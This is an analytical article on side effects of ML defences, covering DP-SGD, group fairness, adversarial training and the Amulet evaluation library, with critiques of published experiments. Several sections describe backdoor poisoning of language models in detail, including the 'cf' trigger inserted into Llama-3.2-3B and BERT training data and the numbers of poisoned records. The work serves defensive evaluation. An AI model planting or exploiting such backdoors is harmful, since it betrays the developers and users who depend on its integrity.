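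Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, come closer to direct evidence of discrimination against people than the results for cats and cars do. They trained a gender classifier on 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned faces and 500 of darker-skinned faces, and DP-SGD reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. The test set had the same proportions, so it contained only about 83 darker-skinned faces, and a single misclassified face changes that group's accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. They found the same pattern in sentiment classification, using 60,000 tweets in standard English and 1,000 in African-American English.

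Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's clearest experiment used handwritten digits. They removed all but 500 of the 5,851 training images of the digit 8 and left the other digits alone. A model trained without DP-SGD then classified 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s correctly. With DP-SGD and a privacy budget of 6.23, accuracy was 77% on 8s and 98% on 2s. The error rate therefore rose almost eightfold for 8s and doubled for 2s, so inequality grew whether measured as the difference between the error rates or as their ratio.

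A random batch of 256 images contains only two or three 8s, so the model needs large gradients from them to learn the digit. Early in training without clipping or noise, the average gradient for 8s had a length of 12, compared with less than 3 for common digits. Clipping to a length of 1 would shorten a gradient of length 12 by eleven-twelfths, but one of length 3 by only two-thirds. The added noise then hides more of what these few 8s contribute. Clipping alone reduced accuracy on 8s only to 93%, so most of the loss came from combining clipping with noise.

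Groups that are rare in the training data do not always lose much accuracy under DP-SGD. In a test on photographs of plants and animals, reptiles were fairly rare, but the model classified them well with and without DP-SGD.

### Does a fair model hide sensitive attributes?

Studies seem to conflict on whether group fairness protects against attribute inference. Aalmoes and colleagues found, through a proof and experiments, that enforcing demographic parity makes attribute inference less successful. Ferry and colleagues, however, inferred sensitive attributes from fair models. In their survey, Duddu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the threat model, because Ferry and colleagues' attacker knows the fairness algorithm and its settings and adapts the attack to them.

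It is easy to see why demographic parity should help against a simpler attacker. Suppose the attacker sees only whether a model approved someone's loan, and guesses which of two groups the person belongs to. The best strategy is to guess the group with the higher approval rate for everyone approved, and the other group for everyone rejected. Its balanced accuracy is

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{bal}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1+\mathrm{DP})$$

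where DP is the demographic parity gap. A gap of 20 percentage points allows 60%, and a gap of zero reduces the attacker to guessing. No cleverer use of the label can beat this limit.

However, the limit depends on its assumptions. It applies to demographic parity but not to equalized odds. The lender with perfect foresight satisfied equalized odds exactly, but its demographic parity gap was 20 points. Developers enforce fairness on training data, and it may not hold on other data. In Chang and Shokri's law data, the equalized odds gap between racial groups was 0.2 points in training and 11.2 points on test data. If the service also returns confidence scores, these can differ between groups even when the approval rates are equal.

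Knowing the fairness constraint gives the attacker another kind of information. Suppose a training set contains four people from each of two groups, and the attacker knows that the model approved exactly half of each group. If the attacker also knows that two of the four approved people belong to the first group and one to the second, the fourth must belong to the second group. The attacker can infer this from the constraint and the other three people's groups, even though the approval alone would not reveal it.

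The two results are compatible because demographic parity removes information from each individual prediction, while publishing the constraint reveals information about the training data as a whole. An attacker who learned an ordinary model's approval rates for each group could draw the same kind of inference. The fair model is more exposed in this respect because its constraint makes public how its own rates are related.

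Duddu and colleagues call the threat model behind Ferry and colleagues' result restrictive and record the overall effect as a reduction in risk. This is reasonable if the attacker is an outsider who sends a few queries. But a developer who publishes the fairness method should also test it against an adaptive attack, just as Song and colleagues gave their attacker the perturbation budget.

### The survey's table of pairs

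Duddu and colleagues combined studies like these into a table of seven defences and eight risks. An arrow shows whether a risk reportedly rises or falls when the defence is used, and a dash marks a pair for which they found no study.

| Defence | Evasion | Poisoning | Model ownership | Membership inference | Attribute inference | Data reconstruction | Distribution inference | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
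| Adversarial training | ● | ↑* | ↑* | ↑ | – | ↑ | ↑ | ↑ |
| Outlier removal | ↓ | ● | – | ↑ | ↑ | – | – | ↑ |
| Watermarking | – | R | ● | (↑) | (↑) | (↑) | (↑) | ↑ |
| Fingerprinting | R | – | ● | R | – | – | – | – |
| DP-SGD | ↑* | ↑* | – | ● | ↓ | ● | ↓* | ↑ |
| Group fairness | ↑ | ↑ | – | ↑ | ↓* | – | ↓ | ● |
| Explanations | ↑ | ↑ | ↑ | ↑ | ↑ | ↑ | – | ● |

The symbol ● marks an intended interaction, and * means the direction depends on the attacker or the settings. The symbol (↑) marks an effect inferred by analogy with poisoning, and R means the defence relies on this weakness.

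The 14 unexplored pairs are:

- **Adversarial training:** attribute inference
- **Outlier removal:** model ownership, data reconstruction and distribution inference
- **Watermarking:** evasion
- **Fingerprinting:** poisoning, attribute inference, data reconstruction, distribution inference and discrimination
- **DP-SGD:** model ownership
- **Group fairness:** model ownership and data reconstruction
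- **Explanations:** distribution inference

The five gaps for fingerprinting are probably the least urgent, because fingerprinting doesn't change the model. It could affect these risks only if the fingerprint revealed information. For the same reason, the two R entries in its row don't mean fingerprinting makes a model less safe. Some fingerprints are inputs that fool the model, so they work poorly on a model that resists evasion.

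Among the pairs with direct evidence of an effect, 22 arrows point up and five point down. This imbalance may mean that most side effects are harmful. It may also reflect which results get published. Duddu and colleagues concentrated on papers from leading venues, and a surprising harm makes a more striking paper than a small benefit or no effect.

The arrows also hide differences within a single cell. Song and colleagues' provable defences lowered membership inference on clothing pictures and raised it on faces, but both results belong in the same cell. Replacing the arrows with numbers would not solve the problem. Adversarial training raised membership inference by 18 points on CIFAR-10, and group fairness raised it by 11 points for one subgroup of law students. The first figure comes from a large image network, attacked with one threshold for everyone, and the second from a decision tree,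 attacked with a separate threshold for each subgroup. The ordinary models also started at 57% and 71% respectively, so the figures don't show that adversarial training is the greater threat to privacy.

The choice of attack can affect measured leakage more than the defence does. On Chang and Shokri's artificial data, an attack with one threshold was 52.9% accurate on the worst-served subgroup of the ordinary model and 60.8% on the fair one. With a separate threshold for each subgroup, the figures were 61.8% and 69.2%. The fairness constraint increased leakage by 7 to 8 points under both attacks. But if one paper had reported 61.8% for the ordinary model and another 60.8% for the fair one, a reader comparing them would have concluded that fairness slightly reduced leakage.

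## Amulet: one library for all three kinds of risk

A fair comparison of side effects would keep the model, data and attack the same and change only the defence. Separate papers rarely allow this, because each research group chooses its own setup. Amulet is a Python library that puts attacks, defences and metrics for all eight risks in one place. Waheed and colleagues had been developing it since 2019 when they first posted their paper on it in September 2025, and they have since revised the paper.

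Amulet grew out of the 2023 survey by Duddu and colleagues, which left the design of such a library to future work. SSG, the research group behind both projects, announced in a 2024 blog post, *Unintended Interactions between ML defenses and risks*, that it was building the tool. The group's project page, *Unintended Interactions among ML Risks and Defenses*, lists Amulet with the survey and two papers on conflicts between defences.

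### Four requirements and eleven earlier libraries

Waheed and colleagues set four requirements for a library of this kind and checked 11 earlier libraries against them. Ten are security, privacy or fairness tools: CleverHans, ART, DEEPSEC, TrojanZoo, ML-Doctor, ML Privacy Meter, DPMLBench, Opacus, AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn. The eleventh, Captum, explains a model's predictions.

| Requirement | Meaning | Result for the 11 libraries |
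|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | Covers current attacks, defences and metrics for different risks | Seven partly, none fully |
| Consistent | Has a uniform, easy-to-use interface | All except DPMLBench |
| Extensible | Lets users add new modules easily | Five fully, ART partly |
| Applicable | Can measure unintended interactions | None |

Waheed and colleagues say that only Amulet meets all four requirements. They also chose the requirements, so the comparison is weak evidence that Amulet is the better library, though the requirements may still be reasonable.

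Breadth matters because an evaluator can't measure how a fairness constraint affects membership inference with a library that has only one of the two. A uniform interface also matters, because two libraries may define the same metric differently. For example, one may add the two equalized odds gaps while the other takes the larger one. An evaluator who combines their results could then mistake the difference for the effect of a defence.

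The test for extensibility is less convincing because it measures documentation. A library passes if it has a detailed guide for contributors that includes coding standards, partly passes if the guide is minimal, and fails if there is no guide. A well-organised library without a guide would fail, even if adding an attack to it took an afternoon.

The last requirement almost restates Amulet's purpose, and Waheed and colleagues' claim that users of the other libraries can at best examine intended interactions seems too harsh. Liu and colleagues' ML-Doctor study measured how DP-SGD affects model extraction, which is one of the 14 pairs for which the 2023 survey found no evidence. ART includes both adversarial training and privacy attacks, so its users can test side effects too. A fairer conclusion is that some earlier libraries can measure a few side effects, but none can do so across security,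 privacy and fairness.

None of the requirements covers how strong the attacks are. If one did, RobustBench, which is not among the 11, would beat Amulet on evasion. The survey also omits Trail of Bits' *PrivacyRaven*, which tests deep learning systems with privacy attacks, and *SACRO-ML*, a package on PyPI that adds safer versions of common training tools for researchers who work with confidential data. Both concentrate on privacy, so including them would not change the finding that no earlier library covers all three kinds of risk.

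### How the library is organised

Amulet groups its code by risk and, within each risk, separates attacks, defences and metrics. Most attacks and defences take a model written in PyTorch, a common machine learning framework, along with settings such as the perturbation budget. Poisoning attacks take a dataset instead, because they act before the model is trained. The metrics then take the output of the attacks and defences.

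All defences against a given risk share the same entry point, the function a user calls to run them. This is `train_robust()` for adversarial training, `train_private()` for DP-SGD and `train_fair()` for group fairness. A user can therefore swap one such defence for another without rewriting the rest of the experiment. An automatic conformance test checks that every defence has the right entry point, and the library will not build if one is missing. The test does not check that the defence works, so a faulty version of DP-SGD with a false privacy guarantee would pass.

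Datasets also share a common format, so any module can read any dataset converted to it. Amulet comes with FMNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA, a census dataset and LFW, another collection of face photographs. Only the last three describe people and include attributes such as sex. To measure attribute inference or discrimination, an evaluator has to use one of these three or supply other data, which is why Waheed and colleagues run most of their basic tests on CelebA.

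A typical experiment measures the effect of adversarial training on evasion and then on model theft:

1. The evaluator trains an ordinary model and measures its clean accuracy.
2. PGD attacks the model and produces an altered copy of the test set. The model's accuracy on this copy is its robust accuracy.
3. The evaluator calls `train_robust()`, which returns a defended model.
4. The evaluator measures the defended model's robust accuracy. The difference from step 2 is the intended interaction.
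5. The evaluator runs model extraction on the ordinary model and again on the defended one. Each run trains a copy, and a metric function reports the copy's accuracy and its fidelity to the victim. The difference between the two runs is the unintended interaction.

At step 4, the code example in Waheed and colleagues' paper tests the defended model on the altered images from step 2, which PGD made to fool the ordinary model. The defended model has different weaknesses, and these images may not exploit them. Suppose it classifies 850 of 1,000 images from step 2 correctly, but only 550 when PGD attacks it directly. The example would then give a robust accuracy of 85%, when the right figure is at most 55%. Running PGD a second time, on the defended model, is enough to avoid the error, but someone who copies the example unchanged will probably overestimate the defence.

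### What it includes and what is missing

The current modules are as follows. Where an attack has no common name, the table gives the researchers who designed it.

| Risk | Attack | Defence | Metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | PGD | Adversarial training | Robust accuracy |
| Poisoning | BadNets, TextBadNets | Outlier removal, ONION | Accuracy on poisoned data, attack success rate |
| Model ownership | Model extraction (Tramèr and colleagues) | Watermarking, fingerprinting | Accuracy, fidelity, false positive and false negative rates |
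| Membership inference | LiRA | DP-SGD | AUC, balanced accuracy, TPR at 1% FPR |
| Attribute inference | Aalmoes and colleagues | None | AUC, balanced accuracy |
| Distribution inference | Suri and colleagues | None | Attack accuracy |
| Data reconstruction | Fredrikson and colleagues | DP-SGD | MSE, SSIM |
| Discrimination | None | Adversarial debiasing | Demographic parity, true and false positive parity, equalized odds, p%-rule |

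BadNets and TextBadNets plant backdoors in images and text, respectively. ONION filters out words that are improbable under a language model. Adversarial debiasing trains a second network to predict the sensitive attribute. Measuring discrimination requires no attack, because the evaluator uses ordinary predictions.

Amulet has no defences against attribute and distribution inference, but an evaluator can still run both attacks on a model with any other defence. The evaluator just cannot study the side effects of the missing defences themselves. Of the seven defences in the 2023 survey, Amulet lacks only explanations. This leaves 41 of the survey's 48 possible side effects within its scope, although seven of these concern fingerprinting, which does not change the model.

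Amulet's more serious limit is that it has only one attack for most risks. Testing with PGD alone can overstate robustness, which is why AutoAttack combines four attacks. Amulet's only backdoor attack for images is BadNets, so a defence that stops only BadNets triggers would look better than it is.

Waheed and colleagues deliberately chose breadth over depth, and hope that other developers will add more. They prioritised methods that had open-source code and that several peer-reviewed papers had already analysed. These methods are well understood but often old. On the package page, they call the defences and risks "state-of-the-art", but in an earlier version of their paper they conceded that most of the modules were not. Amulet is therefore best suited to a first search for side effects. An evaluator who finds one can test it with the stronger attacks in a specialist library.

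### Reproducing known attacks

Waheed and colleagues checked their attacks against published results, repeating each experiment ten times. Their table of baseline results covers six of the eight risks, all except distribution inference and discrimination. Four of the comparisons are:

| Risk and metric | Earlier result | Amulet | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion: robust accuracy | 0.8–3.5% | 3.8% | Similar network, both on CIFAR-10 |
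| Model ownership: fidelity | About 81% | About 94% | Eight classes earlier, two in Amulet |
| Membership inference: TPR | 8.4% at 0.1% FPR | 2.70% at 1% FPR | Deliberately overfitted model in Amulet |
| Attribute inference: accuracy | 53–62% | About 57% | Several datasets earlier, CelebA in Amulet |

The evasion result is the closest match. The models have no defence, so low robust accuracy means a strong attack. On CelebA the models kept a robust accuracy of 9 to 10%, which Waheed and colleagues attribute to the larger dataset (about 202,000 images, compared with 60,000 in CIFAR-10). The number of classes could also matter, since an attacker has nine wrong labels to aim for on CIFAR-10 and only one on the two-class CelebA task.

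The backdoor attack also behaved as expected. Clean accuracy was 91.2% with and without the backdoor, so ordinary testing would not have revealed it.

The higher fidelity does not show that Amulet's extraction attack is better than the earlier one. Waheed and colleagues suggest that the earlier victim models were more overfitted, which makes a model harder to copy. Two models also agree more easily when there are only two classes. Two independently trained models with 91.4% accuracy and unrelated errors would agree on 84% of inputs, more than the 81% agreement in the eight-class study.

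The attribute inference results on the census data are further from the original results than Waheed and colleagues claim. They report accuracies of about 65% for race and 59% for sex, and describe these as close to the original 56% and 58%. They may have swapped the labels, because in a later experiment on the same data the accuracies for their undefended model are nearly the reverse, 59% for race and 65% for sex. Either way, one of the two accuracies is at least 7 percentage points above the original.

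### A weak result for membership inference

Membership inference is the most difficult attack to evaluate. The LiRA attack had little success against a well-trained CelebA model, so Waheed and colleagues overfitted a ResNet-18 until it was 94.2% accurate on training data and 76.8% on test data. The online version of LiRA then had a true positive rate of 2.70% at a false positive rate of 1%. The offline version, which uses no shadow models trained on the record being tested, had a true positive rate of 0.83%, slightly worse than the 1% expected from guessing.

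These figures are much weaker than the original ones. Carlini and colleagues found 8.4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, so they would have found at least as many at 1%, even though their model was not deliberately overfitted. The balanced accuracies are closer, at 60.7% for Amulet and 63.8% for the original. But calling every correctly classified record a member would score 58.7% on Amulet's model, so training the shadow models improved on this rule by only 2 percentage points.

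Differential privacy with a budget of 1 limits every attack to a true positive rate of about 2.72% at the same false positive rate, neglecting δ. Amulet's model was deliberately overfitted and had no privacy defence, yet the measured 2.70% is within this limit, which is a strong guarantee. An auditor who ran only this attack could therefore get identical results from Amulet's model and from one with that guarantee. Converting the 2.70% into a lower bound on the privacy budget gives ln 2.70, or about 0.99. The same calculation on Carlini and colleagues' result gives about 4.4.

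This limits what an evaluator can learn about defences. Even a perfect defence could only lower the true positive rate from 2.70% to about 1%, a difference of 1.7 percentage points, and the 2.70% figure has a standard error of 0.25. If the undefended model leaks more than this attack can detect, a defence could remove all of the undetected leakage without changing the result. Before claiming that a defence protects privacy, an evaluator should check that the attack works well on the undefended model.

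### Adding language models

To test whether Amulet is extensible, Waheed and colleagues added support for text. This required three types of new module: a dataset class for text, a wrapper for language models, and an attack and defence for text backdoors. The existing poisoning metrics worked on the results, and no existing module needed changing. Version 0.6.0 includes these additions, and users can install the text software separately. The documentation has also improved since version 0.4.0, whose page still has placeholders instead of links to the tutorial and the list of modules.

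The test model was Llama-3.2-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model, which classified short texts from the SST-2 dataset by sentiment. Waheed and colleagues fine-tuned it with low-rank adapters, small sets of additional parameters, to avoid retraining the whole model. They then ran Amulet's DP-SGD code on it unchanged, although they had developed that code for images and tables.

This is good evidence that the modules are separate enough to reuse, but the developers know their own code, and an outsider might find the same work harder. The experiment is also a narrow test of language models, because the model only chooses a label. It does not cover jailbreaks or prompt injections, where the danger comes from the text a model writes or the actions it takes. Any guarantee from DP-SGD would apply only to the texts used for fine-tuning, not to the much larger collection used to train the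 original model.

### Defences that share a training run

Amulet cannot yet combine two in-training defences, such as adversarial training and DP-SGD. Each defence has its own entry point that runs a training procedure, and the library has no way to merge these procedures.

Running adversarial training and DP-SGD one after the other would leave the final model without a proven privacy budget. If adversarial training comes first, the model learns from every record without clipping or noise, and DP-SGD cannot undo that later. If DP-SGD comes first, adversarial training on the same records breaks its guarantee. A combined procedure would have to alter each input to raise the loss, clip the gradient from that altered input, and add noise to the sum of the clipped gradients, all within the same training step.

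## Measuring a side effect: protocol and results

Amulet can run an attack against a model whose defence targets a different risk, and Waheed and colleagues used it to measure four side effects. The measurements depend on choices such as how many records the attacker poisons and which undefended model is the baseline.

### Steps for testing one pair

An evaluator who wants to know how a defence affects an unrelated risk can proceed as follows:

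1. Train an undefended and a defended model on the same records, with the same architecture and random seeds. If the attacker needs data, set aside the same records in both cases.
2. Check that the defence lowers the risk it targets. If it doesn't, the experiment only measures the side effects of a failed defence.
3. Check that the unrelated attack works on the undefended model, and retune it for the defended one.
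4. Run the attack on both models and subtract one result from the other.
5. Repeat at several strengths of the defence. If the attack also has a strength, such as the number of poisoned records, vary that too.
6. Repeat everything with new seeds to find out how much of the difference is noise.
7. Check whether lost accuracy alone could explain the difference.

For a risk metric R, a defence of strength s and n seeds, the side effect is the average difference between the two models that share a seed:

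$$\Delta_s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(R(f^{def}_{s,i})-R(f^{std}_{i})\big)$$

The side effect is the mean of the n paired differences, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n. Suppose an attack is 60%, 64%, 58%, 66% and 62% accurate on five undefended models, and 62%, 67%, 59%, 68% and 64% accurate on defended models trained with the same seeds. The differences are 2, 3, 1, 2 and 2 points, so the side effect is 2 points with a standard error of 0.3. An evaluator who compared only the two averages would also get 2 points, but with a standard error of 2.2, and could not tell the effect from noise. Pairing reduces the standard error only if models with the same seed tend to score high or low together.

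Lost accuracy matters because a less accurate model makes more mistakes, including the ones the attacker wants. *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) corrects for this by testing the same sentences with and without the backdoor trigger and subtracting one error rate from the other. If a model classifies 12% of negative reviews as positive when they carry the trigger, and 10% when they don't, the backdoor accounts for 2 percentage points. For other attacks, the evaluator can compare the defended model with an undefended one of equal accuracy, such as one whose training was stopped early. This control is imperfect because stopping early also reduces overfitting.

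A defence can also look good because the evaluator chose the wrong baseline. Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, measure every result against an undefended model:

$$V=\frac{\mathrm{Obj}(\text{defended, poisoned})-\mathrm{Obj}(\text{undefended, clean})}{\mathrm{Obj}(\text{undefended, poisoned})-\mathrm{Obj}(\text{undefended, clean})}$$

Here Obj is whatever the attacker wants to increase, such as the error on a target image. V is 0 if the defence undoes the attack completely, 1 if it makes no difference and more than 1 if it makes matters worse. Suppose poisoning raises an ordinary model's error from 5% to 50%, and a private model's from 40% to 45%. V is then (45 − 5)/(50 − 5), or 0.89, so the defence has barely helped. Comparing only the private models would miss this, because poisoning raises their error by just 5 percentage points. Oprea and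 Jagielski also measure "friendly fire", the harm that a defence does to inputs the attacker never targeted.

### Private training against a text backdoor

Waheed and colleagues tested whether DP-SGD, a privacy defence, also protects against poisoning. They used the Llama-3.2-3B sentiment classifier, with 67,349 training records and 872 test records. The attacker inserted the meaningless word "cf" at a random place in some training texts and gave those texts the target label. For comparison, Waheed and colleagues ran the same attack against ONION, the word filter designed to stop it. They ran each setting five times and report these average attack success rates:

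| Poisoned records | No defence | DP-SGD, ε_dp = 8 | DP-SGD, ε_dp = 1 | ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 7.9% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 8.1% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 8.3% |
| Accuracy on clean texts | About 96% | 93.8–94.4% | 88.1–90.3% | 93.2–94.2% |

DP-SGD almost eliminated the backdoor when the attacker poisoned 67 records, but had practically no effect when the attacker poisoned 3,367. An evaluator who tested only one of these poisoning levels would have judged DP-SGD either excellent or useless against poisoning. The row for six records adds little, because the attack is unreliable at that scale even without a defence. In the undefended runs of the ONION experiment, the attack's success rate with six records ranged from 2.1% to 33.9%.

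ONION's results hardly change with the number of poisoned records, because it removed the trigger from every test input. With 67 poisoned records, DP-SGD at a budget of 8 did slightly better than ONION at the same accuracy of 94.2%, but with 673, DP-SGD did far worse. ONION's steady performance depends on the trigger being a word that stands out. An attacker who knew about the filter could try a phrase of ordinary words, and this experiment doesn't show how well ONION would work against that.

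Part of DP-SGD's apparent success may come from the model making more errors on one class than the other. With a privacy budget of 1 and 67 poisoned records, the model misclassified about 10% of clean test texts but assigned only 2% of the triggered texts to the attacker's class. If the two classes are about equal in size and the trigger has no effect, the model must misclassify about 18% of the target class and only 2% of the other class. A model biased against the attacker's label will have a low attack success rate whether or not it has resisted the backdoor. This bias can't explain a fall from 98.9% to 2.0%, but it makes the small gap between the two privacy budgets hard to interpret. Testing the private models on the same texts without the trigger, as Xu and colleagues do, would show how much the bias contributes.

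### How much the privacy guarantee explains

Waheed and colleagues attribute the pattern to group privacy, the protection that differential privacy gives to several records at once. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, worked out what this implies for poisoning. Let J(D) be the attacker's expected cost, a number that is zero or more and that the attacker wants to reduce. Changing one training record can multiply the probability of any outcome by no less than e^(−ε_dp), so it can't shrink the expected cost by more than that factor. An attacker who changes k records one after another gets from the clean dataset D to a poisoned one D̃ with

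$$J(\tilde D)\;\ge\;e^{-k\varepsilon_{dp}}\,J(D)$$

To cut the cost by a factor of τ, the attacker therefore has to change at least

$$k\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{dp}}\ln\tau$$

records. For a backdoor, the cost can be the share of triggered texts that the model does not assign to the target class. Suppose this share is 98% for a clean model. A reduction by a factor of 1,000 brings it to about 0.1%, an almost perfect attack. Since ln 1,000 is 6.9, the bound requires at least seven poisoned records at a budget of 1, and only one at a budget of 8.

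The measured protection therefore holds against many more poisoned records than the guarantee usefully covers. At a budget of 1, again assuming a clean rate of 2%, the guarantee caps the attack success rate at 5.4% with one poisoned record, 40% with three and 99.8% with six. The measured rate with six records was 1.3%. With 67 records, the guarantee allows a success rate of essentially 100%, but the measured rate was only 2.0%.

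These calculations rest on assumptions that favour the guarantee. They leave out δ, which Waheed and colleagues do not state. With a δ of 0.00001, Ma and colleagues' formula for this case can't rule out even a flawless attack by someone who poisons 13 records. The attacker here also replaces records, so if the budget covers adding or removing one record, each replacement counts as two changes and the minimum drops from seven to four.

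The privacy budget also made little difference. According to the bound, an attacker needs eight times as many records at a budget of 1 as at a budget of 8. But with 673 poisoned records, the two success rates were 50.2% and 54.7%, with standard errors of 4.8 and 4.4 percentage points, which are too large to distinguish the rates. None of this contradicts the bound, which is a worst-case limit and allows any amount of extra protection, but it does mean that something else produced most of the protection.

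One possible explanation is clipping, which acts at both budgets. Waheed and colleagues describe 67 poisoned records as a few outliers that clipping and noise can suppress, and 3,367 as a subpopulation whose gradients reinforce each other. This account is plausible and doesn't need the group-privacy bound. One test is to train a model with clipping but no noise, which has no privacy guarantee. If the backdoor still fails with 67 records, clipping alone is enough to stop it at that number. Other researchers could run this control by building on the example pipeline for text backdoors that Waheed and colleagues distribute with Amulet.

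Another possibility is that the attack was too weak. Ma and colleagues found a similar gap between their bound and their own attacks, and suggest that the bound ignores how a particular model learns and that better attacks may exist. Their attacks targeted private training, whereas the attacker who inserts "cf" takes no account of it. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, take clipping into account when they poison data to measure how private DP-SGD is in practice. A backdoor designed in the same way might succeed with fewer records.

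### Why earlier studies disagree

The 2023 survey by Duddu and colleagues reported that DP-SGD can raise the risk of poisoning, depending on the settings. In the Llama experiment, which used 67 poisoned records, DP-SGD lowered the risk. Other researchers have also reached conflicting results, and differences in their attacks, training methods and baselines explain most of the conflict.

Ma and colleagues attacked private linear models and found that poisoning worked once they could change enough records. In one test, a model with a privacy budget of 1 predicted the quality of 1,598 red wines. By changing the records of 100 wines, about 6%, the attacker could push the prediction for a poor wine towards a high score. The attacks became more effective as the privacy budget grew.

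Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, examined the gradients directly. Poisoned records produced longer gradients than clean ones, often pointing in a different direction, so clipping should limit their influence. In one experiment, a simple model learned to tell pictures of dresses from coats, and the attacker added mislabelled records equal to 40% of the clean data. This lowered accuracy by 2.8% of its clean value, and clipping reduced the drop to 1.1%. Also adding noise brought no further benefit, and the noise was too small to give meaningful privacy.

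A stronger attack defeated the same defence. It lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 17.8%, and the drop grew to 21.7% when Hong and colleagues clipped gradients tightly. They consider this attack unrealistic, but it shows that clipping can make poisoning worse.

Oprea and Jagielski found that private training made models more vulnerable to poisoning. They trained a model to distinguish the handwritten digits 3 and 5, and poisoned its training data with five mislabelled copies of one target image. The median V was 9 at a privacy budget of 2, 17 at a budget of 1 and 27 at 0.5. These ratios somewhat exaggerate the danger, because five records do little damage to an ordinary model, which makes the denominator of V small. Still, V was above 1 at every budget they tested, and the images most affected by poisoning were also the ones that private models most often misclassified.

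Oprea and Jagielski's private method adds a random term to the training objective and doesn't clip gradients. When they tried clipping without noise, the results were mixed. At the best setting, clipping made the model less vulnerable in 60% of cases. They conclude that differential privacy isn't itself a defence against poisoning, although a private algorithm may include a step that protects against it.

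In language models, noise may matter as well as clipping. Xu and colleagues tested BERT, an earlier language model, with backdoors planted by poisoning less than 0.5% of the training data. On a set of short questions, the attack success rate was 95% with clipping alone, 80% with noise alone and 31% with both. On film reviews, the three figures were 50%, 91% and 34%. The combination worked best in both cases, unlike in Hong and colleagues' experiment with a much simpler model.

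The loss of accuracy also varies. Xu and colleagues cut one attack's success rate on a small text model from 94.9% to 0.8% while losing only half a point of accuracy. *Witches' Brew* (2020), a study of poisoned images that are hard to distinguish from clean ones, reports a much larger loss on CIFAR-10, where reducing the attack's success rate below 15% lowered accuracy by more than 20 points.

A developer who needs DP-SGD for privacy may therefore also get some protection against an attacker who controls a few records. Relying on it as the main defence against poisoning is risky unless the developer has tested it on their own model with an attack designed for private training.

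### Attribute inference and the five-point rule

Duddu and colleagues found no study of how adversarial training affects attribute inference, so Waheed and colleagues ran one. They trained models on census records and on face photographs from LFW, with perturbation budgets from 0.01 to 0.1, and gave the attacker half the training data. The attacker tried to infer each person's race and sex.

Waheed and colleagues disregard any change that is smaller than 5 percentage points or within one standard error. A minimum size is sensible, because a large enough experiment will detect changes that are too small to matter. But the importance of a 5-point change depends on the metric. A perfect defence against Amulet's membership inference attack could lower the true positive rate by only 1.7 points, which is below the threshold.

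A difference of one standard error is also a weak test. If a defence has no effect, two averages with equal standard errors still differ by more than one standard error about half the time.

The largest effects on inferring race illustrate both problems. The last two columns divide each change by its own standard error, which combines the uncertainty of both averages:

| Dataset and budget | Attack accuracy, undefended → defended | Counts under the rule? | Ratio if ± means standard error | Ratio if ± means standard deviation |
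|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, 0.1 | 58.6% → 60.6% | No | 1.9 | 6.0 |
| LFW, 0.06 | 66.8% → 72.4% | Yes | 1.1 | 3.6 |

The table has two versions because the published uncertainties may be mislabelled. Waheed and colleagues describe them as standard errors over ten runs, but one CIFAR-10 accuracy in their model theft experiment is 62.65 ± 15.41. Ten runs with that average, none of them above 90%, can't have a standard error greater than 13.8. The 15.41 could be a standard deviation, for example if nine runs reached about 67.5% and one only 19%. If the published values are standard deviations, the true standard errors are about a third as large.

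On either reading, the evidence is stronger for the census change, which the rule rejects, than for the LFW change, which it accepts. On the census data, the attack's accuracy also rose with every increase in the perturbation budget, both for race and for sex (65.1% to 67.4%). If the budget had no effect, five independent averages would be in ascending order only 1 time in 120. So adversarial training probably makes attribute inference slightly easier here. This may be partly because the defended model was also more accurate (83.7% compared with 82.0%), and better predictions of income reveal more about attributes that correlate with it.

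The LFW results are harder to use because the defence partly failed. At a budget of 0.1, adversarial training raised robust accuracy only from 17% to 19%. At 0.06, where the attack on race improved most, robust accuracy was just 33%. At 0.01 and 0.03, where the defence clearly worked, attack accuracy changed by less than 2 points, with published uncertainties of about 4 to 6 points. The attack on sex became slightly less accurate at every budget. Waheed and colleagues conclude that they can't determine the overall effect, and the two datasets together support that conclusion.

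An evaluator can avoid the rule's problems by asking separately how large the change is likely to be and how large it would have to be to matter. A measured change of 1 point with a standard error of 0.5 gives a 95% interval from about 0 to 2 points, which rules out a 5-point effect. The same change with a standard error of 4 gives an interval from about −7 to 9 points. A 5-point rule treats both as "no effect", but the second measurement is too imprecise to rule out a change of more than 5 points in either direction.

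### Adversarial training and model theft

Waheed and colleagues also suggest that adversarial training may make models easier to steal, because it produces more predictable decision boundaries. As they increased the perturbation budget from 0.01 to 0.10, the stolen copy's fidelity rose on all four datasets, although it fell at first on CIFAR-10.

But this compares defended models with each other. The experiment includes no fidelity for a copy of an undefended model, so it can't show whether adversarial training raises the risk at all. Their experiment on outlier removal does include one, which allows a rough comparison:

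| Dataset | Undefended (from the other experiment) | Budget 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 99.1% | 95.3% | 96.4% | 97.0% | 98.3% |
| LFW | 94.6% | 87.9% | 89.1% | 90.7% | 99.7% |
| FMNIST | 92.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.5% | 83.9% | 79.2% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

Only five of the 16 defended models have higher fidelity than the corresponding undefended model. By the five-point rule, fidelity rose once and fell four times. The two experiments may differ in setup, since the undefended census models were 82.0% accurate in one and 84.6% in the other, so the comparison doesn't prove that adversarial training protects against theft. But it removes most of the support for the claim that adversarial training makes theft easier, except on FMNIST, where fidelity rose by about 3 points. Stealing the undefended models from the adversarial training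 experiment would properly test how the defence affects theft.

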